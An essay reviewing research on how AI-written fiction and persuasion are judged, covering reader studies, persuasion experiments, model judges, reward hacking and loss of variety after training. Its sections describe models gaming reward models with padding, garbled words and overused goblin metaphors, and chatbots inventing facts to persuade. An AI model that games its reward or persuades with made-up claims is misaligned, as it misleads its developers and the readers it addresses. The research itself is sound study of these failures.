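Other critics compared the passages line by line and argued that the human authors showed more skill. In the passage from Ursula K. Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, a speaker warns against careless magic and ends with "To light a candle is to cast a shadow." The image is physically true, and people already associate light with good and shadow with harm, so the reader grasps the danger without explanation. In Claude's version, the line "A fever brought down will rise again somewhere" gives the reader little reason to believe that healing causes harm elsewhere.

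Close readers of the same lines have also reached the opposite verdict. One defence of Claude's fever line is that in many fantasy worlds a cured illness moves somewhere else. A reader who accepts that convention can find Le Guin's candle line a truism.

Readers can check parts of this dispute by comparing the two passages. In Mantel's passage, which is about the power of remaining unknown, each sentence gives a reason for the one before. Claude's version is about a man whose letters carry three meanings, and its sentences don't build an argument in that way. But comparing the passages doesn't settle whether a paragraph in a historical novel ought to build an argument.

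These critics also knew which passages were by humans when they wrote about them, and knowing the source can change the reasons people give. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts are better evidence because they explained their choices without knowing the source. Their choices support the critics' view of prompted models, at least those from 2024. But the same experts, using the same kind of close reading, chose the fine-tuned model's prose more often than the human writers'.

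### Bad taste or different taste?

Read argued more bluntly in a 2024 headline that people prefer AI art because they prefer bad art. This claim needs a standard of badness that doesn't depend on anyone's preference. Otherwise it means only that Read dislikes what most people like. Expert agreement is the obvious candidate. The experts in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study agreed with one another far more than the lay readers did, so they were applying something like a shared standard. However, they may share it only because they attended similar programmes.

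Evidence that one reader has missed something would help more. Porter and Machery suggest that people who rarely read poetry mistake the complexity of human poems for incoherence. A reader who makes that mistake might change their mind after someone explains the poem. By contrast, one of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay readers complained that the sentences in an imitation of the novelist David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long". Wallace is known for very long sentences, so the reader had correctly noticed the feature and disliked it. Explaining why the sentences were long might not make that reader enjoy them more.

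An experiment could test whether lay readers who disagree with experts have overlooked something or have different taste. Researchers would ask lay readers to choose between two passages, show them an expert's reasons for preferring the other one, and ask again, without revealing the source. Since people may change their minds just to please an authority, a control group would see equally confident reasons for keeping their first choice. If the expert's reasons persuaded readers much more often than the control reasons did, that would suggest the first choices were oversights. If most readers understood the expert's reasons but kept their choice, that would suggest a difference in taste.

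None of these studies did this. The closest evidence comes from interviews in which 21 of the experts learned which of the texts they had judged were machine-written. One worried about having looked "primarily for just readability" and passed over a more distinctive text. This suggests that trained readers can also settle for the easier passage, but this expert already knew which texts were machine-written, which may have prompted the doubt.

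The fine-tuning results count against the claim that people simply prefer bad art. When experts preferred the machine prose, lay readers did too, by a similar margin. Bad taste can't explain the lay readers' preference in those cases unless the experts also had bad taste.

### What short tests leave out

The writer Ben Mauk objects that the quiz and similar tests compare paragraphs, while people read books. He suspects that, without a person guiding it, a model can't carry characters through several scenes or invent a plot twist that makes sense. Lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment chose human text over that of prompted models in 44% of pairs, but Mauk, who appears to be citing this experiment, writes that they strongly preferred the human text.

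The Villanova study partly answers Mauk, since readers rated complete ChatGPT stories above published ones. But a three-page story is much less demanding to write than a novel, and none of these experiments tested novels. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that passages of up to 450 words can't show plot, structure or character development.

Short passages can also reward different qualities from long ones. One of the three meanings in Claude's version of the Mantel passage is "hidden even from himself". The phrase suggests an interesting character in an excerpt, but someone reading it in a novel would expect later chapters to reveal what the man was hiding, and would feel cheated if the author had no answer. Excerpts can also put a sentence at a disadvantage if it depends on earlier chapters. A speech by the judge in *Blood Meridian* can confuse someone who doesn't know who the judge is,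 and that person may choose the machine's self-contained scene because of confusion they wouldn't have when reading the whole book.

Reading speed may also matter. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's judges worked through pairs in batches of ten, where a passage that needs a second reading is a nuisance. Someone spending an evening with a novel may enjoy going back over a difficult page, or may not understand its importance until 50 pages later. Having to explain each choice probably made the judges read more carefully than quiz takers or visitors to a preference arena, but it may also have favoured qualities that are easy to put into words. A useful check would be to ask the same people a week later which passage they remembered and which book they would like to continue.

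A single comparison also can't show whether a writer repeats itself. Suppose a model ends every story with a character looking out of a window. Each reader in the first Villanova experiment saw only one story, so each could find that ending moving, and the model would score well. Someone who read ten of its stories would notice the habit and might tire of it. The participants with more experience of AI were better at recognising machine stories, and Інше ТВ's *Не такі вже й помиї* (2026) mentions dashes and certain sentence constructions among the signs they used. But recognising a machine story doesn't necessarily mean enjoying it less. To test whether recognition affects enjoyment, researchers would have to give the same readers many stories by one model and many by one human author, without names, and see how the ratings change from the first story to the last.

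## Can persuasive writing be judged by whether it persuades?

Persuasive writing can be judged by how much it changes readers' opinions, as well as by their taste. Researchers can ask people what they think of a policy, have them read a text that argues for it, and ask again. The change in their answers measures only the text's effect, which is one of the three things a high score might mean.

Suppose 1,000 people rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree that a city should close its centre to cars. Researchers randomly pick 500 of them to read a leaflet in favour of the closure. The other 500, the control group, read about gardening. Average agreement rises from 46 to 55 among the leaflet's readers and from 46 to 48 in the control group. The leaflet's effect is 55 − 48, or 7 points. Without a control group, the researchers would attribute all 9 points of the rise to the leaflet, including the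 2 that would have occurred without it.

Measuring such effects precisely takes many people. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the leaflet's effect is about ±2.5 points. Comparing two leaflets to within one point would take about 3,100 readers per leaflet. A control group that reads about gardening can't remove every distortion. People who have just read a leaflet about cars can guess what the researchers hope for and exaggerate how much their views changed, and the control group has no similar reason to exaggerate.

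### Facts by the dozen

The largest experiments used conversations instead of finished texts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the chatbot, agreement rose 9.4 points more than in the control group.

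| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 |
| A reward model picks each reply (open models) | +2.3 |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence, instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

The prompt that asked for facts was more persuasive than every other strategy. Prompts based on respected theories of persuasion, such as one to recast the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain request to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

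But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When prompted for facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were rated accurate. Otherwise it made fewer than 10, and 78% were rated accurate. Taking 25 and 10 as the counts, prompting for facts raised the number of accurate claims from about 8 to 15 and the number of inaccurate ones from about 2 to 10.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to give more and more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing others, according to AIhub.

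A later experiment with skilled debaters also suggests that the volume of text matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched chatbots against elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The chatbots moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed.

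That limit shortened the AI's messages from about 294 words to 55, slowed its replies and reduced its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Because these changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. It does suggest that the AI's lead didn't come from better sentences. The limited AI also exchanged more messages than the debaters, so it wrote roughly a quarter more words per conversation to tie with them.

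More facts don't always make an argument more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. GPT-4.1 raised the share of people who took its side by 17.1 percentage points, but by only 12.7 when it was asked for facts. The models were also more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but the advertisements were short videos, so the difference may reflect the medium as well as the quality of the argument.

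Results from chats may not carry over to essays and speeches. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which puts the message's effect at about 7 points. However, in experiments reported in Argyle (2025), language models were about equally persuasive whether or not they customised the message or interacted with the reader.

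### What written messages achieve

Written arguments by much weaker models already had small effects. In experiments from late 2022, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found that short messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 typically moved Americans' support for a policy by 2 to 4 points out of 100.

In a 2024 study with 3,832 participants, Anthropic compared arguments of about 250 words written by people and by several Claude models. The arguments covered 56 claims on less familiar issues, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Claude 3 Opus shifted readers' ratings about as much as the human writers did. The most effective prompt allowed the model to invent facts and sources.

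Anthropic's control was an argument against an indisputable fact, such as the freezing point of water, and it changed almost nobody's mind. This shows readers weren't answering at random. But it doesn't rule out exaggerated changes, because people who feel pressure to look open-minded may still say they were persuaded about space ethics, even if they wouldn't say so about the freezing point of water.

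The 2026 experiments tested more realistic forms of writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people write a paragraph of political opinion and then edit an AI version until it reflected their view. Other people rated how much they agreed with the opinion before and after reading one of the paragraphs. Among 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs raised agreement by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than the unassisted ones did.

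Readers generally found AI-assisted paragraphs more informative, and their writers more confident and more extreme. The AI had a 2.87-point advantage where it had changed these impressions a lot, and no detectable advantage where it had changed them little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the changed impressions may drive the persuasion. But they also found that AI changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so the larger advantage may partly reflect weaker human paragraphs.

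Donating money is a harder test of persuasion than stated agreement. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short charity appeals, three by GPT-4.5 and three by human writers, and let them give away a ten-cent bonus. In one experiment, the average GPT-4.5 appeal received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human appeal received 12.7%. In another, where the human writers competed for a prize, the averages were 13.3% and 10.5%.

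Participants also rated how persuasive each appeal was, and one of the three questions asked whether it made them want to donate. Yet the rank correlation between these ratings and donations was only 0.34 in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. Noise partly explains the weak correlation, because a person with ten cents can't give much to each of six good appeals. The results still suggest that readers' ratings of persuasiveness are a poor substitute for observing what they do.

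AI labels also affect persuasion differently from taste. Earlier experiments found that telling readers AI wrote a creative text lowers their opinion of it. But *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels made no difference to persuasion. The messages moved views by almost 10 points on average, and most participants believed the labels.

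How persuasive a text appears also depends on which outcome researchers measure. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's attitudes and to get them to act, for example by signing real petitions. They found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and on actions were correlated. Providing information changed attitudes, but they found no sign that it drove actions. A speech that wins agreement may therefore be a poor choice for raising donations.

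### Can a model judge predict a changed mind?

Few studies compare model judges' verdicts with measured changes of mind. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports that people have validated only some automated tests of persuasion. Agreement is strong for tests that score arguments and mixed for tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

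In 2024, Anthropic tested models in place of human readers, measuring how far each argument shifted the models' stated views. The results "did not correlate well with human judgments of persuasiveness". Anthropic suggests that the models may have favoured their own arguments, agreed too readily with whatever they read, or lacked the social understanding the task requires. Each argument had only three human readers, so noise may also have hidden some agreement between models and people.

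Newer models have also done poorly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one marked and one not. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 did best, with a kappa of 0.178.

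A mark records one person's decision, and a poster may have skipped a reply that would have persuaded them, so no judge could score close to 100%. But the models also made systematic errors. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and favoured replies that stayed close to the original post's wording, whereas people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new. Both people and models favoured longer replies. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so a panel of them would probably repeat these mistakes.

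*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a much better result from discussions with the same kind of mark, where its judge's scores separated successful replies from unsuccessful ones well. But unlike the earlier test, *Ψ-Bench* seems to have let the judge read the poster's later reactions, since it left out the same score for counselling sessions that lacked them. Recognising that someone has changed their mind is much easier than predicting it from the argument alone.

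Training a model on measured changes in people's views works better than asking a general-purpose model to judge persuasiveness. For the 2025 chatbot experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's views would shift. At each turn, they used it to select the reply with the largest predicted shift from at least 12 candidates. This produced the 2.3-point gain for open models, so the reward model had learned something about what persuades people. For commercial models the gain averaged only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

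Model judges look better when the standard is people's opinion of an argument. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge chose the same argument as most human readers 72% of the time, while two readers agreed 56% of the time. But the study recorded which argument readers said was more persuasive, without measuring whether it persuaded them. Judges and people can also disagree about style. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), 25 AI researchers valued the emotional resonance of a narrative version, while model judges leaned towards one that set out its reasoning in formal steps.

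#### Nine tests, seven winners

Automated tests of persuasion also rank models differently. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine of them on the same 15 models, and seven different models came first in at least one test. In seven of the tests, a language model played the person to be persuaded. The eight tests that gave reliable scores had an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.25.

Models' willingness to argue as asked explains part of the disagreement. In one test, models had to argue for a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol got a low score because it corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A skilled writer can therefore get a low persuasion score because it declined to mislead.

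### The Korean essays

Schools teach the argumentative essay as a form of persuasion, but markers usually score it with a rubric and never measure whether it changes a reader's mind. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 essays using a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. School students wrote six, and GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 wrote six each.

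All three readers gave every model a higher average total than the students. The models averaged 71.8 points and the students 53.4, a gap of 18.35. Spelling and suitably formal language accounted for 8.19 points of the gap, or 44.7%. Every model essay got full marks for spelling from every reader, so that criterion couldn't distinguish the models.

| Criterion | Students | Models | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
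| Spelling and standard usage | 5.28 | 10.00 | 10 |
| Suitably formal language | 1.39 | 4.86 | 5 |
| Depth of evidence | 1.61 | 3.39 | 5 |
| Creative content | 4.44 | 1.39 | 10 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 3.89 | 2.71 | 5 |

The students did better on creative content and natural phrasing, but the readers disagreed about both. One reader found every model's Korean more natural than the students', and another found the opposite. Two readers gave the students the highest marks for creative content, while the third preferred Qwen2.

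The rubric's weights favoured the models' writing style. Expression counts for half the points in the rubric, but only 10 out of 45 in the national framework that the readers adapted. The weights explain only part of the models' lead. Without spelling and formality, the models would still lead by about 10 points out of 85, because they also did better on evidence, counterarguments and organisation. Creative content would have to count about seven times as much for the students to match the models' score.

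The study is too small to show that these models write better essays than students. It has only two student essays from each of three school levels, and the gap shrank from 24.75 points at elementary level to 8.63 at high school. The readers had also helped design the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed each essay's source as they scored it. The marks do show that a tidy, formal, well-organised essay can outscore others by a wide margin under this rubric with almost no credit for creativity. The study didn't test whether such an essay would persuade anyone.

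### Persuasive but not good

Measuring persuasion avoids the rubric's problem of choosing weights, but it can reward a text for misleading readers, who may not notice. In the contest with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

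Many persuasive texts are also meant to inform, so dishonesty can be a fault in the writing as well as a moral one. If a leaflet on closing the city centre convinces residents with an invented accident figure, it has failed as an explanation, but its persuasion score reflects only that it convinced them. If the question is about craft alone, it is fair to treat dishonesty as only a moral fault, since propaganda can be beautifully made.

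Persuading people by making more claims raises a different problem, because the claims may all be true. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person needs, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last reason is right, padding works, and the measured effect includes something like a length bias. Even if a longer list works because it includes the right argument, a good writer would try to find that argument and build the text around it, and an editor would cut the rest.

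The immediate effect of persuasion may also be a poor guide to its lasting effect. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the debates, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Good writing can also fail to persuade. A good essay may reach readers who already agree with it, or may try to complicate a question rather than settle it. In both cases, its measured effect on readers' opinions would be close to zero.

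Effect is still the right measure for some texts. A charity choosing between two honest appeals has good reason to send the one that raises more, even if a literary critic prefers the other. The comparison is most informative about the writing when the texts are equally long, someone has checked their claims, and the outcome is what the writer wanted. Caffier and colleagues came fairly close to these conditions. They measured real donations, limited every appeal to 280 characters and included an instruction to avoid false claims. The model still had a small lead, so writing more can't explain every advantage models have in persuasion.

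## What happens to prose when models are trained to please these judges?

When developers train a model on a judge's scores, any feature that raises the score becomes more common in the model's writing, whether or not it makes the writing better.

A hypothetical judge shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose a model's stories contain 4 metaphors on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the number is unrelated to quality. The judge measures quality perfectly, on a scale where the stories have a standard deviation of 1 point, but adds 0.2 points for every metaphor. Given two stories, this judge picks the better one 88% of the time, more often than any real judge in the tests on creative writing.

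The model now writes 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest mark. On average the winner is 1.64 points better than a typical draft, compared with 1.77 for an unbiased judge, so the bias has barely reduced the improvement in quality. But the winner has 5.3 metaphors on average. If the developer trains the model to write like the winners and repeats the process, each round adds another 1.3 metaphors as long as the drafts remain equally varied. After five rounds the average story has between 10 and 11 metaphors.

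Quality will probably stop improving before then, which makes the bias more powerful. If all 16 drafts are equally good, the judge picks the one with the most metaphors, which has about 3.5 more than average. Too many metaphors will eventually make the stories worse, but the judge's score will keep rising until one more metaphor lowers quality by more than 0.2 points.

### Goblins and epilogues

A real case closely resembles the invented one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One cause was that OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors when training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality.

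According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response in other modes. Goblin mentions also spread to the other modes. Rewarded answers contained goblins, the model wrote more answers like them, and some of these became examples for later training. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward. A slight excess of metaphors or wistful endings could go unnoticed for much longer, because it is harder to search for than goblins.

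When Motwani and colleagues trained a small model to write stories and rewarded it only for meeting the criteria in a rubric, its score for repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58. One story had a meaningless string of symbols in its first sentence. Their method, which uses pairwise rewards and a staged curriculum, lowered the score to 7.52.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) records such faults in order, because its method adds a penalty whenever a new one appears during training. By step 10 the model was writing dialogue that sounded profound but contradicted itself, such as "I want to die" followed by "You are dead." By step 15 its stories contained garbled words and random foreign characters. By step 25 they ran well past 2,000 words, padded with extra scenes and epilogues, and the reward model scored them above more focused stories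 for the same prompt. A later penalty again targeted length, so the first one had apparently not fixed the problem.

The garbled words may not have raised any scores. If a judge overlooks them, training does not discourage them. Penalties can correct faults that somebody has noticed, but readers won't necessarily enjoy a story without those faults.

### The same story again

Judges score stories one at a time or in pairs, so a model can earn high rewards by writing nearly the same good story every time. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

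In *Verbalized Sampling*, for example, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times to continue the words "Without a goodbye," and it wrote that "Elara vanished", that her side of the bed was cold, and that a man called Liam was looking for her or staring at what she had left.

They also measured variety in poems by Tulu 3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, scored 45.4% for variety in meaning. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation.

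#### The typicality account

Zhang and colleagues argue that much of this loss begins with the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge easily processed text as better and truer. Raters may therefore favour typical text, even when a less typical answer is equally good. The typicality account describes a rater's reward as

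r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and r_true is the answer's real usefulness. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model would give that answer, which measures how typical the answer is. The weight α measures how much raters favour typical text, and ε is noise.

Preference training usually balances the reward against a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible result of that trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β). Substituting the formula for *r* turns the typicality term into an extra power of the original probability:

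π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, which makes likely answers more common and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose a base model opens the story with a vanished lover 50% of the time, a farewell email 30% and a dying star 20%, and all three openings are equally good. With γ = 3, the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. Without typicality bias, γ would be 1 and the probabilities wouldn't change. Under this account, even a perfect reward model would reduce variety, because it would reproduce the raters' bias.

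To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt and measured how predictable each answer was to two base models. People tended to rate the more predictable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using the other.

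This is good evidence that raters prefer predictable answers, but equally correct answers can differ in quality. The more predictable answer may also be clearer, and raters may be rewarding its clarity. The estimates use the average predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they don't show how large γ would be for a story.

The Tulu figures suggest that preference data isn't the main cause of the loss of variety. About 71% of the loss happened during training on example answers, before preference training began. Zhang and colleagues claim only that typicality bias is one cause among several, and their figures fit that.

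#### Asking for five stories

Verbalized Sampling proposes a remedy of the same name that requires no training. The user asks for five answers, each with a probability, instead of a single answer. When used on Tulu after preference training, this raised the variety of its poems from 10.8% to about 30%, so the model could still produce much of the variety that the training had hidden.

People also noticed a difference when they rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average for stories rose from 2.74 to 3.06, while asking for several stories gave 2.76. For jokes it rose from 1.83 to 3.01, but asking for several jokes already gave 2.93. People rated only variety, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality using EQ-Bench's rubric for stories and poems.

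*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later found that, on simple questions with many possible answers, Verbalized Sampling had no consistent advantage over asking for a list. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for a list and 87.2% with Verbalized Sampling. Llama 8B did slightly better with Verbalized Sampling, at 93.8% compared with 92.4%. Listing answers to simple questions is very different from inventing plots, so Verbalized Sampling may still help more with stories.

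### Different models, same metaphor

Switching to another company's model may not bring much variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that models repeat both themselves and one another. The study tested more than 70 models, according to the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2026).

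The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* describes a test in which 25 models each wrote 50 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. The 1,250 answers formed two main groups, one built on "time is a river" and the other on "time is a weaver". When asked to describe iPhone cases for a shop, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The two models' answers were 81% similar on average.

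Jiang and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest shared training data, text from other language models in that data, or similar methods of preference training. The typicality account offers a related possible explanation. If two base models learned from similar text, their most likely answers would be similar, and sharpening would make both models give the same answer more often. In the example with three openings, two such models would choose the same opening 38% of the time before sharpening and 64% afterwards.

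The study also collected 31,250 human ratings and choices, with 25 people judging each example. Model judges and reward models matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even among answers of similar overall quality. People often disagree about stories, so a developer who uses these models' scores as rewards for story writing is relying on them where they are less reliable.

### Where the variety goes

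The most detailed evidence comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The paper studies Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from every stage of training. Each version wrote 16 stories for each of 500 prompts, and the researchers measured the average distance in meaning between stories for the same prompt. A distance of 0 means the stories are effectively the same.

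| Stage | Assistant model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| After training on example answers | 0.276 | 0.240 |
| After preference training | 0.225 | 0.205 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.202 | 0.199 |

By another measure, the base model's 16 stories were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and the finished models' stories were as varied as about 2.6. Although the reasoning model's stories were similar, their wording became more varied, and its score for vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

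As with Tulu, most of the loss of variety came before preference training (78% for the assistant and 88% for the reasoning model), when the models learned from example answers written by other language models. The reasoning model's examples came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The assistant started from the reasoning model trained on those examples and regained a little variety when it learned from several GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers to use examples from many sources, although both models ended up with almost the same variety.

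These results suggest that companies' models may also be similar because many of them learn from the same few teachers. Those teachers had usually had preference training, so a rater's taste for typical text could reach a new model through the teachers' examples. This is an inference from the Olmo results, because the experiment didn't vary the teachers' preference training.

Some of the lost variety may have been worthless. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate how much of the loss came from removing wrong answers and how much from narrowing the range of right ones, and the proportions varied greatly by task. Nobody can make that separation for stories. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so someone who wants one story is probably better off with a finished model, though an editor who wants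 16 different stories may not be.

### Does training on code flatten prose?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code alone barely changed the variety of Olmo's stories in Karouzos and colleagues' data, which is evidence against the idea that prose is dull because developers now train models so heavily on those subjects. Olmo's developers had trained the base model on each subject separately, without example answers or preference training. The base model's story-variety score was 0.540, compared with 0.543 after training on mathematics and 0.533 after training on code. Versions that trained for longer scored 0.546 for mathematics and 0.539 for code. GPT-4.1-mini rated the separately trained models' stories no worse than the base model's, preferring them about half the time.

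The evidence on other requests is less clear. On a set of general instructions, the code-only version's variety fell from 0.319 to 0.178, but the version trained on code for longer scored 0.314. In the finished Olmo models, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was the last training stage, and it reduced story variety only slightly.

These results count against the idea that learning code or mathematics automatically flattens stories. However, Olmo 3 is a small model with 7 billion parameters, and leading companies may train on code for far longer. No person compared the stories, so the experiment would have missed any change that readers notice but GPT-4.1-mini doesn't. It also can't test whether companies neglect prose because their staff and computing power are busy with code.

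*Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, an essay on gwern.net, blames preference training instead. It argues that developers have made chatbots boring on purpose, and that a chatbot's stories show only the minimum that the underlying model can do. Its main evidence is that the essayist's GPT-3 stories from June 2020 still read well, even though GPT-4 is far better than GPT-3 at programming. This comparison rests on one reader's judgment of selected samples.

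Fine-tuning GPT-4o on authors' books supports part of the argument, since a chatbot with weak prose learned to write passages that experts liked. But GPT-4.1-mini strongly preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's, which suggests that the usual training also improves the typical story. The essay's claim is about what a model can do at its best, so a fairer test would have human readers compare the best of many base-model stories with the best of many chatbot stories.

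### Training that readers noticed

The clearest success in training a model to write stories came from training with rubrics. In a blinded comparison by Motwani and colleagues, readers chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, though the test couldn't detect whether the model's stories had become less varied.

The evidence is less direct for reward models fitted to story preferences. Xia and colleagues' reward model chose stories that readers ranked highly, but choosing the best of 16 is only the first step in the invented example with metaphors, and the researchers didn't go on to train a writer with it. They did find a problem that could affect such training. When they trained the reward model to compare human stories with machine ones, it learned very quickly but performed poorly, which they attribute partly to surface differences between the two. For about 10,000 pairs, they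 therefore had two models continue the same story and showed only one of them the human author's continuation. Both texts were then machine-written, so the reward model couldn't succeed just by recognising a human style.

*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) instead proposes training story-writing models with a generative reward model, which gives written reasons for its judgments. Reading those reasons could help a developer spot a bias towards metaphors before the story-writing models learn to overuse them.

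A developer could also subtract points for slop phrases, using a count like EQ-Bench's. The Olmo results suggest that this has limits, since the stories' wording became more varied while their content became more alike. A model that loses points for "Elara vanished" might still write about the same cold bed and only change the missing woman's name. *PRISM* (2026) summarises other recent methods that reward rare outcomes or variety in meaning. These address the repetition more directly, but they need a check on quality because a garbled story also differs from the others.

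#### Feedback on stories

Stahl and colleagues trained models to comment on stories instead of writing them. They rewarded comments for identifying the story's most serious problem (priority), being specific to the story, and suggesting changes that would improve it (actionability). Three small reward models, trained on human ratings of 1,920 comments, supplied the scores. Five people with experience of writing or editing then rated comments from several versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B on a scale from 1 to 5:

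| Version | Reward model's priority score (0–1) | Human rating: priority | Human rating: constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.67 | 4.23 | 3.55 |
| Trained on all three rewards | 0.87 | 4.24 | 3.69 |
| Trained on actionability alone | 0.83 | 4.45 | 4.01 |

People saw the gain in constructiveness, and both trained versions also beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 3.19. But with all three rewards, the reward model's priority score rose by 0.20 while the human rating for the same quality barely moved. Raters could still have given higher scores, since they gave the third version 4.45. Training had apparently raised the reward model's score in ways that people didn't recognise as better priorities. The priority reward was also the least accurate of the three. Its scores correlated at 0.54 with human ratings on held-out comments, compared with 0.65 for actionability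 and 0.87 for specificity.

The raters judged only the comments, and nobody tested whether authors who followed them wrote better stories. *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used machine feedback to revise stories, though without training the model. Three copies of a model each write a science-fiction story of about 300 words, comment on the others' drafts, and revise their own without seeing the others' revisions, which is meant to keep the stories from growing alike. With a small Llama model, GPT-4o gave the revised stories an average of 4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.54 for a single draft and 3.84 when the copies could read one another's revised drafts. Nine students also marked stories, but only those from the new method, so we can't tell from their marks whether it improved the writing.

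## Has model writing improved?

Developers usually describe each new model as a better writer than the last, and readers' votes mostly support this. But in 2026 several writers, a well-known investor and the head of OpenAI said that newer models write badly, or worse than older ones. Others think the prose is no worse and that people have read too much of it. These groups are often judging different kinds of writing or using different standards. A model can get better at stories while its work emails become harder to read, and its prose can be better than in 2023 but still dull.

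### What the ratings show

In Arena's overall table, the leading Google model scores 238 points higher than an early GPT-4 from 2023, which implies that it would win about 80% of matchups between them. Most of the votes in that table are on questions rather than requests for writing, but the creative-writing ranking also favors newer models. In November 2026, its top five models were all newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which date from 2025 and ranked 61st and 163rd.

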